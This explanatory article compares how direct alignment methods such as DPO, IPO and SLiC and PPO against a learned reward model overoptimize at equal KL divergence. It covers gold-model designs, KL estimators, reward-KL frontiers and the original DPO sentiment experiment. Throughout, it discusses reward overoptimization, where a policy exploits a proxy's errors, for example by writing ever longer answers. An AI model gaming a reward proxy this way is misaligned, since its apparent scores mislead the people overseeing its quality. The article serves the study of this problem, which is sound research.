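# Overoptimization at equal KL divergence: direct alignment methods compared with reinforcement learning against a reward model

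## What is being compared, and why is KL divergence held equal?

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model. Developers take a model that already answers prompts, usually because they have fine-tuned it on good example answers, and adjust it towards the responses that people prefer. They use a set of comparisons, each containing a prompt, two responses, and a label from a human rater or another model that indicates which response is better.

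Two families of methods learn from such comparisons. Reward-model reinforcement learning (reward-model RL) trains a separate reward model to score responses, then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, usually with proximal policy optimization (PPO). Direct alignment trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Its best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), dates from 2023 and is still in use. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert lists Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 among the late-2025 models trained with DPO or a related method.

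Direct alignment methods and reinforcement learning against a reward model can both overoptimize, meaning that past some point the training objective keeps improving while the responses get worse. The question is which loses more quality at the same KL divergence from the starting model.

That starting model is the reference policy ("policy" is the field's word for a language model under training). The usual measure of how far a trained model π has moved from the reference policy π_ref is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

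$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here x is a prompt and y is a response sampled from the trained model. KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. At a KL of 5 nats, the trained model assigns its typical response about 150 times (e⁵) the probability that the reference policy does.

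### The first route: a reward model, then PPO

Reward models usually use the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula that converts scores into choice probabilities. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding a constant to every response's score for a given prompt doesn't change it.

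The language model then trains on this objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

PPO optimizes this objective by trial and error. The current model generates responses, and PPO scores each one by its reward minus β times its log-ratio log(π/π_ref). PPO then shifts probability towards the higher-scoring responses, and the updated model generates new ones. PPO also limits the size of each update, which somewhat slows the model's drift from π_ref even when β is zero.

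In this objective, β is the weight on the KL penalty. At β = 0.1, one more nat of KL divergence improves the objective only if it brings more than 0.1 units of extra reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the language model may produce only a few high-scoring answers.

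### The second route: DPO in three steps

Rafailov and colleagues started from the same objective and removed both the reward model and the trial-and-error loop.

Step one is to solve the objective on paper. For any reward r, the best possible policy is the reference policy reweighted by reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

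The term Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, so the formula isn't directly useful for training.

Step two turns the formula round to express the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Step three puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so both carry the same β log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. What remains depends only on probabilities that the two language models can compute. Write y_w for the preferred response, y_l for the other, and h for the gap between their log-ratios:

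$$h=\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

The DPO loss for one pair is then −log σ(βh). Minimizing it is ordinary classification on a fixed dataset. Each update raises the probability of y_w relative to y_l, and the update is largest for pairs the model currently ranks wrongly. DPO has no reward model, but it still has a proxy for quality because β log(π/π_ref) serves as an implicit reward.

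In DPO, β sets how much the model must change to express a given strength of preference. Suppose raters choose one response over another 80 percent of the time, or at odds of four to one. The loss is lowest when βh equals log 4, so at β = 0.5 the model must raise the odds of the preferred response, relative to the reference policy, by a factor of 4², or 16. At β = 0.1 the factor is 4¹⁰, about a million. A small β permits large drift in both DPO and PPO, but PPO penalizes drift on the responses the model writes during training, while DPO never samples from the model and controls drift only through the pairs in the dataset. Lambert writes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his online book, that the data and β fix DPO's final KL in advance, whereas an RL run moves according to its latest batches. This holds for DPO only at the exact optimum. Real DPO runs stop before reaching it,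 so their KL also depends on the length of the run.

If the data fully determine the Bradley–Terry scores and both methods reach their optimum, both produce the same policy. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves this even for preferences that do not follow the Bradley–Terry formula, as long as the best-fitting scores are finite. Any difference in overoptimization must therefore come from these conditions not being met in practice, through causes such as limited data and imperfect optimization.

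### IPO and SLiC: other losses on the same pairs

The condition that scores be finite can fail. Most preference datasets hold one label per pair, so each pair looks unanimous, and no finite h minimizes −log σ(βh) for such a pair. Minimizing the loss therefore keeps increasing h, whatever the value of β. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that this can happen even where the true preference is only 80 percent, because a small number of labels may all agree. They argue that RL against a reward model avoids the worst of this by accident, because in practice the reward model's scores stay finite and the KL penalty still has some effect.

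Their remedy is identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with a squared one and gives h a target:

$$\left(h-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

The constant τ in IPO has the same role as β in DPO. In the IPO paper's simplest example, the reference policy splits its probability evenly between two responses, and raters always prefer one of them. DPO gives that response all the probability at every setting of β, while IPO at τ = 1 gives it 62 percent. The paper's experiments use problems with three or four possible responses and leave language models to later work. The argument also concerns how far DPO drifts at a given β, so it doesn't settle how good DPO's responses are at a given KL divergence.

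Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) is slightly older than DPO. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, adapted it to human feedback with a hinge loss, which stops pushing once the preferred response leads by a set margin:

$$\max\left(0,\;\delta-\log\pi(y_w\mid x)+\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\right)-\lambda\log\pi(y_{\mathrm{target}}\mid x)$$

The last term, weighted by λ, rewards the model for keeping a standard answer likely and acts as a KL penalty. In the variant trained directly on human comparisons, the loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer without leveling off. Zhao and colleagues suspected this happened because other models had written the responses in the dataset.

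In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) later wrote all three methods as one formula with a different loss function for each, adding a reference policy to SLiC. The table uses this common notation for every method except IPO, which is in its original form. The original and common forms of IPO are equal up to a constant factor when β = 2τ.

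| Method | Loss on one pair | Where the push on h stops |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(βh) | Nowhere, though it weakens as h grows |
| IPO | (h − 1/(2τ))² | At h = 1/(2τ); beyond it the loss pulls h back |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − βh) | At h = 1/β |

### Overoptimization and the gold-model design

A reward model's score is a proxy for what people want. If the longer answer was better in every comparison the reward model saw, it may learn to reward length itself. A language model trained against it will then write longer and longer answers, even after the extra length stops helping. To track this effect, researchers need to measure true quality many times during training, and human ratings are too expensive for that.

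In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they could query as often as they liked. They treated this model's score, the gold score, as the true measure of quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the one it scored higher in each pair, and the researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90 percent of those labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked its proxy score and its gold score.

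The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. Larger proxies and more data both gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The design treats the gold model as perfect, so it leaves out the error that arises because labels from real people can fail to reflect what those people want.

Gao and colleagues plotted these curves against KL, which they treated as a resource that optimization uses up. They compared PPO with best-of-n sampling, which does not train the language model but samples n responses from it and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The standard formula for best-of-n's KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 6 nats at n = 1,000 and 10 nats at n = 60,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that this formula can overstate the true KL. PPO used far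 more KL than best-of-n, both to reach its gains and to lose them again. Best-of-n searches close to the reference policy, so its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. In PPO each update builds on the last, and without a penalty KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score.

The curve therefore depends on the method as well as the reward model. The paper concludes that KL should not be used to compare how much optimization different algorithms have applied. Some changes to a model raise its KL without affecting either score, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal.

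Despite that warning, the objective that PPO and DPO share gives a reason to use matched-KL comparisons, which compare two methods at the same KL from the same reference policy. At equal KL, both methods incur the same penalty, however much optimization each took to get there. The method with the higher gold score therefore also has the higher value of gold score minus β times KL, for every β. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* describes such comparisons as customary.

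*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the gold-model design to study how much KL a given amount of preference data can support. It used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In theory, the useful KL budget grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons M, and the best achievable gain grows with the square root of that logarithm. Increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, only about doubles log M. The measured peaks fit the square-root-logarithmic form closely, with R² between 0.97 and 0.99 with noise-free labels, although a plain logarithm fit almost as well for the smallest proxy.

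Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and reweighted sampled responses instead of training a policy, so their result does not compare PPO with DPO. It does imply that a fair comparison must train both methods on the same amount of preference data, because that amount affects where the peak falls.

### Why final checkpoints mislead

The simplest comparison, training each method to the end and seeing whose responses judges prefer, can be badly misleading when quality rises and then falls as KL divergence grows. If two methods follow the same curve, with its peak at 10 nats, but one run ends at 12 nats and the other at 40, the second model will be clearly worse only because of where its run stopped. Had the runs ended at 2 and 10 nats, the model that drifted further would have looked better.

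Gao and colleagues repeated their PPO runs with different KL penalties and found that the gold score depended only on the KL a run had reached. A stronger penalty made the run settle at a lower KL on the same curve, much as early stopping would. They cautioned that the result may be sensitive to other training settings.

Setting β to the same value in both methods does not fix the problem, because equal β does not produce equal drift even among direct alignment losses. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) compared several offline losses on a small model and found that all of them peaked at the same KL, each at a different β. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues (2024), IPO generally ended at a lower KL than DPO or SLiC at the same β, and a 1-billion-parameter model drifted much further than larger ones. Training time matters too. With weak constraints, their models gave the best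 responses after a quarter of one pass through the data and got worse from there.

The remedy is to save many checkpoints at several values of β and plot gold score against KL for each method. The upper edge of a method's points is its reward-KL frontier, the best score it reaches at each KL. Comparisons between frontiers don't depend on when each training run was stopped, but they still depend on how thoroughly each method's settings were searched.

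### Four meanings of "degrades more severely"

Once there are two curves, the claim that method A degrades more severely than method B can mean any of four things.

| Meaning | What it says about A and B |
|---|---|
| Lower gold score at a given KL | At the same number of nats, A scores below B |
| Lower peak | A's best gold score at any KL is below B's best |
| Earlier peak | A reaches its best score at a smaller KL (it has a lower peak KL) |
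| Larger fall after the peak | Over the same further distance in nats, each from its own peak, A loses more |

Whether best-of-n "degrades more severely" than PPO depends on the measure. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, best-of-n gained more than PPO from the first few nats, so it had the higher gold score at low KL. But its gold score peaked earlier than PPO's, and at a lower value.

The warning about methods that use a lot of KL also applies to some of the four meanings more than others. Suppose half of a method's KL comes from wording changes that don't affect quality. Its curve is then a horizontally stretched copy of the curve for a method without those changes. It rises more slowly, peaks at twice the KL and falls more gently. The method looks more robust when judged by peak KL or by the fall after the peak, although the responses at its best checkpoint are no better. Only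 the height of the peak is unaffected by the stretching.

Developers with a trustworthy measure of quality can stop at the best checkpoint, so they care most about the highest quality a method reaches. Without such a measure, they can't tell when quality has peaked, and how far it falls afterward matters more.

### PPO against DPO, and online against offline

Standard PPO and standard DPO differ in at least three ways. PPO has a separate reward model, uses an RL algorithm, and is online, meaning it trains on responses sampled from the current model. DPO has no reward model, uses a classification loss, and is offline, meaning its responses were fixed before training began. A gap between the two could come from any of these differences or from several together.

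Other combinations exist. Online DPO keeps the classification loss but collects fresh responses and new preference labels as the model changes. In one variant of SLiC, Zhao and colleagues had the fine-tuned model write eight responses per prompt before preference training, ranked them with a trained model, and applied the hinge loss to the resulting fixed pairs. This variant is still offline, although it uses a learned measure of quality.

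Papers have tended to study one contrast at a time. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) varied the source of the training responses and found that online methods generally did better at the same KL and reached higher peak performance. Around the same time, Rafailov and colleagues tracked how the performance of direct alignment methods declined in a purely offline setting, but they did not run PPO for comparison. Findings about online and offline training support a claim about PPO and DPO only to the extent that fresh samples explain the difference between PPO and DPO.

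## How good a yardstick is KL divergence?

A matched-KL comparison needs a KL value for every checkpoint. Researchers estimate this value from a sample of responses, because nobody can compute the exact sum over every possible response. An error in the estimate shifts a checkpoint left or right on the plot of gold score against KL, which can make one method look better than another. Even a perfect estimate would measure only how far a model has moved, and models that have moved equally far can differ greatly in quality.

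### Estimating KL from samples

The standard way to estimate KL divergence is to sample the trained model's responses to a set of test prompts, compute the probability of each response under the trained model (π) and the reference policy (π_ref), and average log(π/π_ref). This estimate equals the true KL on average, but the log-ratio varies widely between responses. It is negative for responses that are less likely under the trained model than under the reference policy, so a small sample can give a negative estimate even though the true KL is never negative.

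Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, measured this error on GPT-2, a small model they had trained with DPO to write positive film reviews. They sampled 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts, which were the first few words of reviews. The KL was 6.76 nats. With one response per prompt, the estimate had a standard deviation of 0.16 nats, which fell to 0.07 with five responses and 0.05 with ten.

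An error of 0.16 nats is too small to affect most comparisons, but that figure assumes 512 prompts. With 32 prompts and one response each, the error would be about four times as large, or 0.64 nats. The choice of prompts adds more error, because KL varies between prompts and a small set may be unrepresentative. Measuring both methods on the same prompts removes much of that added error from the comparison.

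The choice of estimator matters too. Many training libraries use one that John Schulman proposed in 2020, known as K3. With ρ = π_ref/π, it replaces the plain log-ratio −log ρ, known as K1, with

$$\rho-1-\log\rho$$

K3 is never negative, and in theory the added term ρ − 1 averages to zero. But when Amini and colleagues applied K3 to whole responses, it gave 6.28 nats instead of 6.76, with a standard deviation of 2.54 at one response per prompt. This happened because a few negative reviews were likely before the DPO training and very unlikely after it, which made ρ enormous. Training code usually applies K3 to one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) describes that version as less variable than K1.

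Amini and colleagues propose a more precise estimate. At each position in a sampled response, both models already assign a probability to every next token, so the KL between those two distributions can be computed exactly. Summing these values over the response gives an estimate that is never negative and needs no extra runs of the model. Its standard deviation was 0.11 nats with one response per prompt.

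### The estimator also changes the trained model

RL training uses the same formulas for its KL penalty, so the choice of estimator can move a method's reward-KL frontier. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with the standard estimate of the penalty's gradient and 18 with their own, using the same RL algorithm and β between 0.01 and 0.1. They then computed a single frontier from all 36 models. Their estimator produced 76 percent of the models on that frontier, and 95 percent of the frontier models with a KL divergence below 5 nats.

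Shah and colleagues tested the effect of where the KL penalty enters the training code. They trained two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, on mathematics problems, and scored answers with an automatic check instead of a learned reward model.

| Estimator and position | Effect on the gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1, subtracted from the reward | Correct for the sequence-level KL | Stable |
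| K1, added to the loss | Averages to zero, so there is no real penalty at any β | Often unstable |
| K3, subtracted from the reward | Biased | Collapsed |
| K3, added to the loss | Penalizes a different quantity, the forward KL at each token | Stable |

The last row is the usual setup in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that scores each response against others to the same prompt. It did worse than putting K1 in the reward. For the 7-billion-parameter model at β = 0.05, K1 in the reward led by an average of 6 percent on mathematics and 19 percent on science questions outside the training domain.

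Two papers can therefore both report "RL with a KL penalty" at the same β even though they used different penalties, or no working penalty. Measuring KL after training places each checkpoint correctly on the horizontal axis, whichever penalty produced it. But the penalty still affects the model's quality, so a frontier for PPO depends partly on how PPO was implemented.

### Whose responses, and in which direction

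The KL used so far is the reverse KL, which is averaged over the trained model's responses. As RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* explains, it penalizes the model for giving probability to responses that the reference policy would not produce. The forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), is averaged over the reference policy's responses instead. It is large when the trained model has stopped producing responses that the reference policy often produces.

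Reverse and forward KL can differ a lot. Suppose the reference policy splits its probability evenly between two responses and the trained model gives the first one 99 percent. The reverse KL is 0.64 nats and the forward KL is 1.61. As the second response's probability falls towards zero, the reverse KL levels off at 0.69 nats while the forward KL grows without limit. Two models with equal reverse KL may therefore have lost very different amounts of the reference policy's variety.

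With offline methods, it is easy to average over the wrong responses. A DPO run already computes log(π/π_ref) for every response in its dataset, so averaging those values needs almost no extra computation, but the current model didn't write those responses. According to PyTorch's documentation page for the K3 estimator, *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the formula still gives a nonnegative number when applied to tokens from another source, but it no longer estimates either KL. The term itself is also used inconsistently. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses "KL divergence" for the log-ratio of a single dataset response.

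Measuring a DPO model's KL divergence correctly requires sampling new responses from the model and scoring them with the same probabilities used to sample them. Researchers often sample at a low temperature, which makes likely tokens even likelier. If they score those samples with the model's ordinary probabilities, the result is not the KL divergence of either the low-temperature model or the ordinary one.

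### Longer responses have more KL

A response's log-ratio is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. If a model's responses average T tokens and its drift averages d nats per token, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=d\,T$$

Longer responses have a higher KL even if the model's choice of words has changed no more at each token. At a constant 0.05 nats per token, responses of 100 tokens give a KL of 5 nats and responses of 200 tokens give 10.

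This matters because DPO often lengthens answers. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two human preference datasets, one of dialogue and one of summaries. In the dialogue data, preferred answers averaged about 80 tokens and rejected ones about 76, but the DPO models' answers were about twice as long as those in the data.

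They then subtracted a small penalty per token from the reward that DPO implicitly fits. After two passes through the dialogue data, the penalized model had a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, with less than 40 percent of the KL and answers almost half as long. Halving the length would by itself halve the KL. Most of the apparent gain in KL efficiency therefore came from shorter answers, and the rest from roughly a fifth less KL per token.

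However, length doesn't fully explain differences in KL divergence. Across all their runs, Park and colleagues found only a weak correlation between KL and length. Some length-penalized models trained at a low β wrote answers as short as those from ordinary DPO at β = 0.5, but had significantly higher KL and higher win rates.

Length can distort the quality score as well. Park and colleagues used GPT-4 as their judge and note that it favours long answers. Ordinary DPO reached its highest win rate within the first tenth of an epoch, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the reference policy's, and further training only added KL and length. Longer answers can thus raise a checkpoint's KL and its win rate at the same time. Judges that correct for length only partly solve this. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that a model's score on one length-corrected benchmark varied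 between 23 and 29 percent when only the length it was told to write changed.

Dividing KL by the number of tokens creates a different problem. If a model adds 100 tokens of standard closing text to a 100-token response, and the reference policy would also have written that text, KL per token falls by half while total KL stays the same. Total KL is also what β multiplies in the objective that PPO and DPO share. It is therefore sensible to match models on total KL and report average length as well, so that readers can see how much of a difference in KL comes from length.

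Lu and colleagues address length in the training loss instead. In DPO, a long preferred response contributes more terms to the implicit reward than a short rejected one, which exaggerates the reward gap between them. They randomly select the same number of tokens from both responses before computing the loss. This changes the model DPO produces but not how its KL is measured.

### Equal distance, unequal quality

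Suppose a prompt has four possible responses and only the first is good, so a model's quality is the probability it gives to that response.

| Model | Probabilities | KL (nats) | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| A | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

KL divergence measures how far a model has moved from the reference policy, but not in which direction. Models A and B are the same distance from it, since 0.7 log(0.7/0.4) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.4) is 0.25 in both cases, but one is much better than the reference policy and the other is much worse.

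A low KL therefore doesn't guarantee safety. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect policies with a high proxy reward and a low real reward even at moderate KL. A high KL doesn't always mean damage, either. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), researchers adjusted a reward model so it would not overrate unfamiliar responses, then optimized a policy against it with no KL penalty. The policy drifted far from the reference policy but still produced high-quality responses.

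A low KL can also mean that a run learned very little. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024) compared DPO with two direct alignment methods that average over tokens to reduce the effect of length. At their best settings, those two methods had lower KL than DPO. Among the top 10 percent of settings, DPO had the lower KL, but only because many of its runs had failed to improve on the reference policy. Comparing average KL across runs would have counted those failures in DPO's favor.

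Even model A could have reached a higher quality at its KL of 0.25 nats. It took probability only from the second response and left the third and fourth unchanged. Reducing the probabilities of all three bad responses by the same proportion would have raised its quality to 0.75, the highest any policy can reach at that KL. Real language models also have a maximum achievable quality at every KL.

### The most reward attainable at a given KL

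Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, a paper from Apple, derive that limit and measure how close PPO, GRPO and best-of-n come to it. They write λ for the weight on the KL penalty, which is β in the objective above. If π* is the policy that maximizes that objective, its gain in average reward over the reference policy is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]=\lambda\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi^*)\right]$$

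The sum in brackets, reverse KL plus forward KL, is the Jeffreys divergence.

The proof starts from the same rearrangement DPO uses, r = λ log(π*/π_ref) + λ log Z. Averaging both sides over the responses of π* gives λ times the reverse KL, plus λ log Z. Averaging over the reference policy's responses gives minus λ times the forward KL, plus λ log Z. Subtracting the second from the first removes log Z and leaves the formula.

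In the four-response example, the best policy at 0.25 nats corresponds to λ = 0.665. The two KL values add up to 0.526, and multiplying that by λ gives 0.35, the gain from 0.4 to 0.75.

Earlier work described the gain as growing with the square root of KL, and the Apple paper presents its formula as disproving that rule. The two agree exactly when the reward follows a normal distribution under the reference policy, but the new formula holds for any reward distribution.

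The formula can't be used directly because it refers to a policy that nobody has trained. Monteiro Paes and colleagues rewrite the gain as the covariance, under the reference policy, between a response's reward and its weight exp(r/λ)/Z. A researcher can then sample many responses from the reference policy, score them, and weight each by exp(r/λ). The weighted average score minus the plain average is the best possible gain at that λ, and the KL divergence can be computed from the same scores. Repeating this for values of λ from 0.01 to 10 traces the whole frontier before any training.

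They did this on two tasks, with 10,000 sampled responses per prompt. They used a 1-billion-parameter model for TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts to summarize, and a 7-billion-parameter model for BeaverTails, a set of prompts designed to draw out harmful responses. They ran 15 configurations each of PPO and GRPO on TL;DR and 13 of each on BeaverTails. The table gives the largest reward gain within the KL range that the estimated frontier covers, up to 7.96 nats for TL;DR and 9.14 for BeaverTails.

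| | TL;DR | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical limit | 0.387 | 2.764 |
| Best-of-n | 0.385 | 2.722 |
| GRPO, best configuration | 0.282 | 2.117 |
| PPO, best configuration | 0.214 | 2.084 |

PPO's best configuration reached 55 percent of the limit on TL;DR and 75 percent on BeaverTails. The two best PPO runs on TL;DR were so noisy that the paper's main comparison uses a third run, with a gain of 0.187. At every KL divergence tested, PPO and GRPO were well below the frontier, while best-of-n was on or close to it.

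Part of the agreement between best-of-n and the limit comes from the method of reweighting 10,000 samples, which can't represent a KL above log 10,000, or 9.2 nats. Near that ceiling, almost all the weight falls on the single best sample. Best-of-n with n = 10,000 also picks the best of 10,000 responses, so the two are bound to give similar gains there. The agreement at lower KL is stronger evidence. The agreement also has a theoretical basis. Best-of-n weights a response with reward r by a power of F(r), the share of responses that score lower, while the optimal policy weights it by an exponential of r. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) shows that the two policies are identical when F is a suitably shifted exponential.

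The Apple experiments leave out DPO because it has no explicit reward model, so they can't show whether DPO or PPO is closer to the frontier. They also score responses with the same reward model that PPO and GRPO optimized, so they show how efficiently PPO turns KL into proxy reward but don't measure overoptimization, which would require a separate gold score.

The paper analyzes overoptimization theoretically. If the proxy overrates a response by ε, optimal training multiplies that response's weight by exp(ε/λ), where λ is the strength of the KL penalty. For an error of one unit, the factor is 2.7 at λ = 1 and about 22,000 at λ = 0.1, so weakening the penalty rapidly magnifies the effect of the proxy's mistakes. Averaging the scores of n reward models shrinks the loss in proportion to 1/√n, provided that their errors average out to zero. A bias that all the models share, such as a preference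 for longer responses, would remain.

### What equal KL can establish, and what other budgets would measure

When two methods start from the same reference policy and share the same evaluation prompts and gold score, a gap at equal KL means that one method gets better responses from the same amount of drift. The gap can't be explained by one run having drifted further from the reference policy, but the comparison doesn't identify the actual cause.

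A method can have a low gold score at a given KL because it exploited errors in the proxy, or because some of its KL came from changes that improved nothing. Gao and colleagues raised the second possibility, and PPO's distance from the frontier suggests that this effect can be large. Scoring every checkpoint with one proxy, trained on the same preference pairs, would help separate the two causes. If two models have equal KL and equal proxy scores but different gold scores, the proxy's errors are the likely cause. If they have equal KL but one is lower on both scores, that model has probably used its KL inefficiently.

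Two models with equal KL may also differ in how well they have kept the reference policy's other abilities. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe KL as a stand-in for retained capability, but KL measured on summarization prompts only measures drift in summarization. A model could stay close to the reference policy on those prompts and drift much further when asked to write code.

Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also points out that a run with a stronger KL penalty may need more training steps to reach the same KL. It adds that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL, but Gao and colleagues did not find this effect in their PPO runs.

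An equal-compute comparison would give each method the same processor time and compare the best gold scores. PPO would use part of that time for sampling, while offline DPO could use it to try more settings or train a larger model. For best-of-n, the result would depend on whether the time needed to generate the n responses is counted.

An equal-label comparison would train each method on the same number of human judgments, with β and the stopping point tuned separately for each. This is the relevant test when human judgments are the scarce resource. A reward model trained on those judgments can score any number of new responses, whereas online DPO with human raters needs new labels throughout training. KL can differ between methods in this test, so a method whose gold score peaks at 20 nats could beat one whose gold score peaks at 8, even if the first method had the lower gold score at every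 KL up to 8.

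## Why did DPO come out ahead of PPO in the first comparison?

In the 2023 paper that introduced DPO, Rafailov and colleagues compared it with PPO at matched KL divergence. DPO earned more reward at every KL divergence, even when PPO could train on the true reward. The experiment measured how much reward each method achieved for a given KL divergence, not how badly each declines when optimized too far.

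### The sentiment experiment

The task was to continue a film review so that it sounded positive. Each prompt was the first two to eight tokens of an IMDb review. A sentiment classifier, which estimates the probability that a text is positive, served as the true measure of quality. Because the classifier could score any response with little compute, the researchers could plot a full reward-KL frontier for each method.

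The reference policy was GPT-2-large, a model from 2019, fine-tuned on IMDb reviews. It generated four continuations for each of 25,000 prompts, which gave six pairs per prompt and 150,000 pairs in total. In each pair, the continuation with the higher classifier score counted as preferred.

DPO trained directly on these pairs. For ordinary PPO, the researchers first trained a reward model on the same pairs for three epochs, also starting from GPT-2-large, and kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. Another baseline, PPO-GT (for "ground truth"), used the classifier's own score as the reward instead. The experiment also included two simpler methods. One fine-tuned the model on preferred responses only, and the other, unlikelihood training, raised the probability of preferred responses and lowered that of rejected ones without DPO's weighting of the pairs.

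| Method | Setting varied | Values |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Target KL, in nats | 3, 6, 9, 12 |
| DPO | β | 0.05, 0.1, 1, 5 |
| Unlikelihood | Weight on lowering rejected responses | 0.05, 0.1, 0.5, 1 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred responses | Random seed | Not listed |

PPO code with a target KL usually strengthens the penalty when the model drifts past the target and weakens it when the model is below the target. The sweep had 22 runs. Four runs each for DPO, unlikelihood, ordinary PPO and two versions of PPO-GT would account for 20 of them, so most settings probably had a single run.

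The researchers generated responses to test prompts every 100 training steps until convergence, and recorded the average true reward and the KL summed over all tokens in a response. Each run therefore contributed many points to the plot.

This setup suited DPO. The reference policy had written all the responses in the pairs, and the labels contained no errors, whereas many real datasets contain responses from other models and labels from raters who disagree. Error-free labels let a long DPO run keep drifting, but the frontier also included checkpoints from before most of that drift, so the drift hurt DPO little.

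### Did any method overoptimize?

DPO's frontier lay above PPO's throughout. PPO did worse by two of the four meanings of "degrades more severely". Its gold score was lower at a given KL, and its best score was also lower, since DPO reached the highest reward of any method tested. The other two meanings, an earlier peak and a larger fall after it, apply only if the score eventually falls as KL grows, and Rafailov and colleagues report no decline in the sentiment experiment.

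The design made a decline unlikely. PPO-GT trained on the same score that the researchers used for evaluation, so there was no gap between proxy and gold score to exploit. DPO and ordinary PPO learned from a proxy, but they had 150,000 error-free labels from the classifier that later scored their outputs. The PPO runs also aimed for a KL divergence of at most 12 nats, which may have been too small to expose the reward model's remaining mistakes.

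The gold score was also narrow. It measured only sentiment, so a repetitive string of praise could score close to the maximum of 1. If a method's reviews became less fluent or less varied as its KL grew, the reward axis would not show it.

The paper's closing discussion leaves overoptimization in DPO as an open question, with a slight fall in DPO's win rate late in training on a separate dialogue task as a possible example. The paper's dialogue and summarization experiments compared win rates at different sampling temperatures without matching KL. On summarization, DPO's best win rate against human-written summaries was about 61 percent and PPO's was 57 percent, a difference that could partly reflect how far each model had drifted from the reference model.

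Later work did find that DPO declined on summarization. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) plotted gold reward against KL for a 1-billion-parameter model, with three random seeds per method. The DPO runs ended after 100,000 samples because longer training made the models worse. Ordinary PPO stagnated after that point, while PPO with a retrained reward model kept improving. The sentiment result is therefore not evidence that DPO is safe from overoptimization on harder tasks.

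### Was the reward model too weak?

Ordinary PPO could have lost because its reward model was poor. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) interpret the result this way in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. This interpretation fits their theory that DPO has the advantage when the policy can represent the best solution but the reward model can't represent the true reward.

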